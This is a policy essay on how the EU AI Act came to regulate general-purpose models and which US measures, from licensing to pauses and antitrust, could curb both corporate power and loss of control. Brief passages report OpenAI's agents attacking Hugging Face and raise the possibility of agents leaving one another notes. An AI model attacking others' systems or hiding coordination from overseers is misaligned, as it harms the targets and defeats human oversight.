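The European Commission's draft of April 2021 effectively exempted the developers of general-purpose models from its main duties. Those duties depended on what an AI system was for, and a model that can write both poems and credit reports has no single purpose. If a bank adapted such a model to assess borrowers, the bank would have had to comply, but the model's developer would not.

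Rogue AI was not a serious topic in Brussels when work on the AI Act began. *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, says that the ethics professor Thomas Metzinger unsuccessfully asked the Commission's expert group for limits on AI "that people can no longer understand and control".

The Future of Life Institute, which later organised the call for a pause in AI training, was among the first to object to the exemption. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-3 had shown bias against Muslims and spread extremist content, rather than warning of human extinction. The paper also argued that small European firms would have to make American models comply with the law without being able to examine them properly. That October, digital rights groups including EDRi and Access Now joined the institute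 in an open letter asking for duties on developers, according to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022).

In April 2023, researchers led by Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute and Alex Hanna and Timnit Gebru of the DAIR Institute asked for much the same thing, weeks after Gebru had publicly criticised the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. The researchers' brief, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* (2023), argues that developers choose the training data and design, so customers can't fix every fault that results. For example, a model might repeat somebody's medical records, whatever product it ends up in.

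The brief also attacked a loophole in the national governments' December 2022 agreement to put some duties on developers. A developer could escape those duties by stating in its instructions that customers must not use the model for anything high-risk. Large companies could then have passed all the responsibility to smaller ones with a standard disclaimer.

The Future of Life Institute wanted to close the same loophole. Its *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, July 2023) mentions bias and market concentration, but adds chemical, biological and cyber weapons and alignment failures. Fear of dangerous AI seems to have helped the shared cause. After the experts' warnings that spring, 12 members of the European Parliament called for rules on powerful general-purpose AI (SiliconANGLE, *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI*, 2023).

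The institute may have picked the arguments most likely to persuade officials. But the two groups did agree that developers should be accountable for their models. They disagreed about how to check the models. Brakel and Uuk wanted outside auditors to test each model on a range of benchmarks and certify it before release. The brief warned that narrow benchmarks could turn scrutiny into "a superficial checkbox exercise", and called for civil society to help decide what to look for. This difference mattered little while both groups were trying to get the Act to cover developers.

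### Three governments push back

Companies wanted the law to keep regulating how AI is used. Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 to focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. That month, two leading members of the European Parliament proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Members also reported 67 meetings with lobbyists about AI, more than in any other month. Parliament later settled for lighter requirements for these systems. The lobbying may have contributed to this change, but the proposal would also have covered many harmless uses, as one conservative member complained.

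Companies had better access than their critics. Of the 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials reported in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society. Meta also sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles, which few campaign groups could afford to produce. These figures don't measure how many officials changed their minds.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. In a joint paper, quoted in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), they wrote that the risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. An official in the European Parliament called this "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv's *France, Germany,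 Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023). The Future of Life Institute also opposed the plan, arguing in its statement *Protect the EU AI Act* that voluntary codes are weak substitutes for law.

Corporate Europe Observatory treats the three governments as allies of the big American companies, but they also had their own companies to protect. France hoped that the start-up Mistral would become a European rival to OpenAI, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Someone who fears American corporate power could therefore have opposed the rules to help European competitors, though those competitors' American ties weaken the argument. Mistral's investors included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Aleph Alpha relied on American companies for its cloud and chips.

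Negotiators reached a deal that December after 36 hours of talks. Against the three governments' wishes, developers' duties became law and the Commission gained the power to fine developers. Google failed to stop the extra tier for the most advanced models. Microsoft, which had asked in October for rules that covered only the most capable models, got closer to what it wanted. The heaviest duties apply only to those models, though every developer has some duties on transparency and copyright. The Act left much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice.

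Companies also won a concession on high-risk uses. Uber had objected to treating all AI used in employment as high-risk. Negotiators agreed in principle to a "filter" that would let a company decide for itself that its system posed no significant risk. More than a hundred civil society organisations protested, and Parliament's own lawyers criticised it. Brakel and Uuk had already objected to a similar clause, arguing that a company that profits from a product shouldn't decide whether it is safe to sell. So at least one group best known for fearing extinction also defended the rules on everyday harm.

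### Which risks must companies assess?

The Commission appointed independent experts, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, to write the code's chapter on safety. A developer can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, but one that doesn't sign has to show this another way.

The main dispute was over which risks every developer of the most capable models would have to assess. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, reports that Google and Microsoft used identical words to ask that assessing the risk of "large-scale, illegal discrimination" become optional. The third draft made that change. Developers had several workshops with the experts during the drafting, while civil society had only one, after the third draft was released.

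The open letter *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025) objected that the draft also made it optional to assess the risk of child sexual abuse material and of fake sexual images of real people. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the free-speech group Article 19 signed it. So did The Future Society, which had warned in 2023 that companies were racing to build models they themselves called dangerous. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the talks. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute complained that the Commission was "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech".

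Both sides could quote the Act's definition of systemic risk. It includes harm to fundamental rights, but only if the risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. On a strict reading, discrimination against job applicants doesn't qualify, because small, old programs discriminate too. The signatories replied that a risk can be systemic because of how many people it reaches. The strict reading is closer to the word "specific", but it gives the mention of fundamental rights little effect.

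The final version, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, names four risks that developers must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Developers must also draw up their own list of other possible risks. The code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, child sexual abuse material and "concentration of power". If a developer learns that its model ranks women's job applications lower than men's, it has to consider discrimination. But if it concludes that weaker models do the same, it can decide that the risk isn't systemic and stop there, which it couldn't do if the risk were that its model could help someone make nerve gas.

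This is a little stronger than the third draft, and the manipulation category covers some threats to elections and vulnerable groups. The code even includes the corporate-power argument, but a company has to judge whether its own power is a systemic risk. Saeri and colleagues found that large companies almost never acknowledge such a risk.

The code partly supports the claim that attention to catastrophic risk displaces attention to everyday harm. According to the open letter, one reason given for the third draft was that many companies already used similar safety frameworks. Those frameworks deal mostly with catastrophe, and Meta's and Google's left out bias. If companies' voluntary lists of dangers became the model for the compulsory one, then years of talk about catastrophe helped determine what the law would require. But the companies still had to ask for discrimination to be removed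 from the list, and some of the people most worried about advanced AI objected when it was.

Companies seem to have objected less to the safety rules than to other rules. Someone at a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to outside testing was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. The European Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, but not Meta. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, not those on copyright and transparency. The reason may be that assessing whether a model could help terrorists costs a company less than paying the writers whose books it used.

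### Why the rules on hiring have to wait

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to impose fines. From then on it could also demand information, inspect models and order recalls (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Models that were already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

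OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about three weeks before these powers began. Under the code, companies should assess risks during development as well as after release, so a similar failure now could give the Commission an early test. The Commission may not have enough staff for the job. The experts who wrote the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* urged it, in a statement published with the chapter, to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

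The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but that summer the EU postponed them in a law known as the Digital Omnibus. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts. The Commission can already penalise a developer that ignores the risk of chemical weapons, but until December 2027 an applicant unfairly rejected by hiring software has to rely on older laws against discrimination and misuse of data.

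This looks like what critics of AI safety feared, but the timing alone doesn't show that one concern pushed out the other. The Omnibus also banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images, with effect from December 2026. The open letter had called for the code to cover both harms, among others, and neither is a catastrophe in the sense AI safety researchers usually mean.

The evidence for a general retreat from regulation is stronger. A European Parliament research paper, EPRS (2025), describes a new push, following a 2024 report by former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi, to simplify EU rules and catch up with competitors. The Commission also dropped a proposed law that would have helped consumers claim compensation for harm caused by AI. That law could have been useful against both careless employers and developers. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet,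 2025) reports that the American government sent a letter opposing the code.

According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, businesses were asking for a delay by July 2025, but the Commission was still refusing. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) claims that the Omnibus proposals contain the big technology companies' requests. Similar wording is some evidence of their influence, but the Commission wanted to cut regulation anyway.

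The Commission's explanation was that technical standards weren't ready. This is a real problem, because a firm that sells hiring software needs to know how to test it for bias and what records to keep. But this explanation partly overlaps with industry pressure. Someone involved in setting standards told Corporate Europe Observatory in 2023 that technology companies often led the work, because few campaign groups could spare the staff. That gave companies a chance to slow the standards down, though there is no evidence that they did.

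Late standards also don't explain why the code, which the experts finished in about nine months, was ready first. One possibility is that officials cared more about dangerous models than about unfair hiring. A simpler explanation is that the code's safety chapter had to suit only the 5 to 15 developers that the experts expected it to cover, while the high-risk standards have to work for banks, schools, employers and police forces. Because they affect all these organisations, the high-risk duties also have more opponents, including governments that wanted exemptions for their own police.

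The displacement explanation would be much more convincing if records showed that officials moved staff from the standards to the code, or put off the high-risk duties because catastrophe seemed more urgent. A second postponement in 2027 would help test the Commission's explanation, because if the standards were ready by then, they could not explain the new delay.

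## What should regulators put first?

The EU started with its rules for dangerous models and left hiring software for later. The United States has no comparable federal law, so its legislators can still choose which to regulate first. Some measures would both restrain AI companies and make them less likely to lose control of their AI, but others would reduce one danger while making the other worse.

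### Nine measures compared

The entries in this table are judgements, for the reasons given below it.

| Measure | Power of AI companies | Risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Lower | Lower |
| Incident reporting | Slightly lower | Lower |
| Independent audits | Lower if the company doesn't choose the auditor | Lower for dangers that auditors can test for |
| Liability | Lower, though small firms suffer most | Lower, except for the worst disasters |
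| Licensing | Could go either way | Lower |
| Antitrust | Lower | Higher if more rivals race |
| Public ownership | Lower, but the state gains power | Depends on who supervises the state |
| Limits on data centres | Lower in local politics, higher for owners of existing sites | Little change unless they cover training |
| Pause or ban | Grows more slowly, in the same hands | Lower if other countries take part |

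Whistleblower protection is a strong candidate because secrecy makes both dangers worse. Employees are often the first to notice that a model is misbehaving or that a manager has ignored a warning. They can also put pressure on a company long before a court does. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, says this pressure works partly because companies fear losing staff they need. Companies will fear this less if AI takes over most of the staff's work.

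Regulators and rival companies can learn about a fault from incident reports before it causes trouble elsewhere, but a company can report every incident and still dominate its market. Auditors can also look for faults that a company has missed or doesn't want to disclose, but they can only test for dangers somebody has thought of. For example, an auditor visiting OpenAI in April 2026 probably wouldn't have checked whether its agents could leave one another notes.

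Liability gives companies a reason to take care, except against disasters too large for any company to pay for. It is hardest on small firms, because a judgment that Google could easily afford might bankrupt a start-up.

Antitrust and public ownership change who owns AI, which the other measures mostly don't. But antitrust could add more competitors to the AI race, and public ownership could make the state more powerful. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would create a public fund to share out profits. It would also give the public a role in managing AI companies, according to The New Republic. Public managers might insist on more precautions.

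Limits on data centres are popular, as the local votes of November 2026 showed. A town that can refuse a data centre can make the company that wants to build it bargain. But if a national moratorium made computing power scarce, companies that already owned data centres could charge more for it, and no newcomer could build its own. That might protect Amazon and Microsoft from competitors better than a licence would. A moratorium would slow the training of larger models, but the machines that trained today's models would keep running. An essay in Common Dreams supports using data centres as leverage but opposes an indiscriminate halt, which would affect hospitals too.

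A pause on developing the most powerful systems would give researchers time to work out how to control them. But the companies would keep their chips, customers and existing models, so today's leaders would probably still lead when the pause ended. If only American companies paused, Chinese developers could use the time to catch up.

### Would a licence protect the biggest companies?

Under a licensing system, a developer needs the government's permission to release a powerful model, or even to train it. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) describes political institutions as slow. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wants mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, with the government able to block models that fail. An executive order that President Trump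 signed in June 2026 created only a voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* warns that such rules could lead to regulatory capture. Its hypothetical example is brand-name drug makers designing an approval process so expensive that nobody could sell generics.

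This depends heavily on the details. Suppose, for illustration, that testing costs $20 million per model. That would add 40% to the cost of a $50 million training run but only 0.2% to the cost of a $10 billion one. Exempting every run under $1 billion would solve most of the problem, since a developer just above that threshold would pay only 2% extra. Amodei has repeatedly asked for lighter rules for smaller companies, as an article in Lawfare notes. A licensing requirement could even hurt the leading companies, because the most capable model is usually the first to need a licence. If a regulator had held back GPT-6 Astra for four months, OpenAI's rivals would have had that time to catch up.

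Big companies are more likely to benefit by influencing the regulator. The regulator would need people who understand the models, and many of them work for the companies. Anthropic has also circulated a draft federal bill, which Wiblin criticises. Under it, the government could halt a training run only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to a single court in Washington. The government would have to explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. Each order would expire after 45 days, so stopping a model for a year would mean winning the case about eight times. The draft would also bar states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports.

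Courts need to check this power, because a president could otherwise halt training at any company that displeased him. But Wiblin is right that the draft makes the power very hard to use. The draft suggests a kind of capture in which companies get a regulator too weak to stop any of them, rather than one in which Anthropic seeks strict rules to crush its competitors. Accusations of capture can also be useful to companies. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders who want no regulation have promoted attacks on safety campaigners, including the claim that the campaigners entrench OpenAI and Anthropic.

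Licensing could therefore reduce both dangers, but only if the regulator had its own experts and could say no to the largest applicant.

### When is a slowdown a cartel?

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and asked the American government to support an international effort to slow development. More than 1,300 people signed. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise the letter. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* treats the non-profits' links to other safety groups as evidence of a premeditated campaign, though people who share a worry often organise together.

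Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators, with the same kind of access as employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same pledge within hours.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does best by racing, whatever the others do. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, compares it to a stag hunt instead. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and each leaves to chase a hare only if he stops trusting the others to stay.

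The difference affects what an agreement needs. Suppose two companies each get 4 if both slow down and 2 if both race, while a company that slows down alone gets 0. If racing alone is worth 5, each company should race whatever its rival does, and a promise without penalties is worthless. But racing alone may be worth only 3, because the leader's AI might cause a disaster that ruins the leader too. Let *q* be the probability that the rival slows down. Slowing down is then better if

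4*q* > 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*)

which is true when *q* is above two-thirds. In this case inspectors could make the agreement work without any fines, by raising each company's confidence in the other from, say, 50% to 70%. Landemore and Tang doubt that the evaluators Amodei and Altman promised could do this. The companies would engage them and define the risk thresholds, which wouldn't reassure a rival, let alone the Chinese government. They want a citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, to help set the pace.

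American competition law is another obstacle. Courts usually treat an agreement among competitors to produce less as illegal in itself, however good their reasons. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that this might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic had suggested. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust action may deter companies even from testing models together or sharing safety information. One solution, proposed in Lawfare, is for the authorities to announce that they will judge good-faith safety research by its overall effects. That would help with joint testing, but an agreement to withhold products probably needs its own law.

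Regulators could reasonably suspect a cartel if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to train no larger models for six months. The companies would save billions of dollars on computing while customers kept paying for the old models, and they could stop worrying that a rival would release a better one. Because the agreement would serve both safety and profit, nobody could infer the companies' motives from their signing it.

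The terms would be more revealing. A safety agreement needs inspectors and a limit on dangerous training, but it doesn't need promises about prices or customers, or rules that stop newcomers from building models below the limit. A public authority should decide when it ends, because companies profiting from a pause might prolong it, while companies losing money might end it too soon.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits its signatories to much less. Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. These commitments don't look much like a cartel, but they do little to slow an AI race.

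Truthout complains that the *Pacing the Frontier* letter does not address who owns AI companies. A slowdown managed with the government could make officials depend on the few companies building advanced AI to define its dangers and write the rules. The complaint applies even more to the Accord, whose signatories run the companies it covers. This is a good reason to keep companies from controlling a slowdown, but not to oppose one. Changing who owns the companies would take years, and a publicly owned company could also race.

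### An order of priority

Which danger is larger depends heavily on whether companies can control their AI, and outsiders still learn about that mostly from the companies. Regulators should therefore start by requiring incident reports, protecting whistleblowers, and choosing the companies' auditors. These measures help against both dangers, cost companies little compared with their other spending, and provide evidence for deciding whether to take more drastic ones. California and New York already require some of these measures.

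A report can't stop a dangerous training run, so the first federal law should also give a regulator the power to stop one. A court should oversee that power without requiring the regulator to show when a catastrophe would happen. Congress could create the power before anyone agrees on when to use it. Antitrust cases to separate cloud businesses from AI developers could go ahead at the same time.

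Anyone who thinks companies will probably lose control of their AI within a year or two should put a pause ahead of all this, since audits take time to set up. Those confident that companies will keep control should start with antitrust instead, and may see no need for a pause. A government can end an unnecessary pause more easily than it can recapture an escaped AI, which is a reason to prepare for a pause even if it seems unlikely to be needed. A long pause would also harm people, such as patients waiting for drugs that better AI might help discover.

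### Strange allies in Washington

American politicians have agreed more on the need to do something about AI than on any particular law. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. After Congress refused to stop the states, Trump tried to do so by executive order that December, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. The Nation reports that the order allows the attorney general to sue states over their AI laws and tells regulators to withhold money for broadband and other projects. In March 2026 Trump proposed a national framework that would override state laws.

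Safety campaigners and critics of monopoly united against letting federal law override state laws, but this stance may also have hurt the safety campaigners' cause. In *the flood*, Leicht describes a draft federal bill that combined real safety gains with limits on state laws. Safety groups rejected it forcefully, and one, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Representative Lori Trahan that ignored the bill's safety benefits. The groups may have been right to hold out for a better deal, but if they reject every compromise on state laws, they may end up with no federal safety rules.

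On 15 September 2026 the Future of Life Institute held the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, where Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, attacked "oligarchs". According to The New Republic, Sanders urged Trump to make a deal with President Xi Jinping to slow AI down, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI entirely. Their disagreement matters because a pause without China would be much harder to sustain.

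Sanders has introduced bills that address both corporate power and rogue machines. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed banning data centre construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. His sovereign wealth fund bill deals with ownership. On 23 September he and Representative Greg Casar announced a third bill, to ban superintelligence. Casar warned of AI "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI", quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

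The bill that Sanders and Casar summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It defines superintelligence very broadly, including systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A court might decide that this covers models already on sale, in which case the bill would ban them as well as future ones.

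The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats in November, but Trump can still veto bills, and he has promised to encourage superintelligence. If these bills don't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

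The AI Now Institute and the media group More Perfect Union held their own event, the People's AI Assembly, in New York on 19 October. Mayor Zohran Mamdani backed a major expansion of New York's data centre moratorium there, and the speakers included Naomi Klein and Karen Hao. The camps remain far apart. In November, the institute's *Press* page carried a summary of an interview in which its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, separated real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims".

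Voters don't seem to need this separation. In The New Republic's *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, a candidate for Congress recalls planning to avoid AI for the first few months, but hearing about it at every event in the first week. Parents asked about addiction and scams. A 73-year-old watermelon grower complained about the price of fertiliser and also brought up rogue bots that might "just kill us all".

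### Should safety campaigners fight the companies?

themayadecline (2026), in *I was Zohran’s campaign manager*, a LessWrong post from 14 November, argues that AI safety is "fundamentally the same type of fight" against corporate power as the left's earlier ones. The author managed Mamdani's general election campaign and now advises Guardrails Alliance, a political group allied with the Democrats. Any rule that meaningfully reduces the risk of extinction will also reduce AI companies' profits, the argument goes, so campaigners shouldn't expect help from OpenAI or Anthropic when it matters. Rules against everyday harms would help too, because they make society more resilient to a catastrophe.

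"Any" is too strong, since a company can gain from a safety rule that hurts its rivals more. But the argument works well for a pause or a ban, and Anthropic's draft bill supports it.

One objection is that safety would become a partisan cause. A reader of Transformer, a news site about AI, commented that a purely left-wing movement won't move a right-wing administration. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely replies that partisan attacks work when the policy under attack is unpopular. He points out that Trump backed down on tariffs under intense partisan criticism. This is plausible as long as Republican voters want AI companies regulated, but they could change their minds if they came to associate the issue with Sanders.

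The November elections don't settle the dispute. All five candidates whom Guardrails Alliance opposed in the general election lost, including one Democrat. Public First supported candidates from both parties, and most of its Republicans lost. Gage (2026) warns in *The AI factions* that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from the wave of Democratic victories.

Campaigners could also lose allies inside the companies. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, according to McHugh's *Leading AI safety advocate likely to run for president*. An openly hostile movement would probably not receive such gifts, though it would be freer to oppose Anthropic's bill. Employees may be less put off by hostility than their employers. Researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, which threatens AI companies with dissolution, and Guardrails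 Alliance itself gets some of its money from people who work in the industry.
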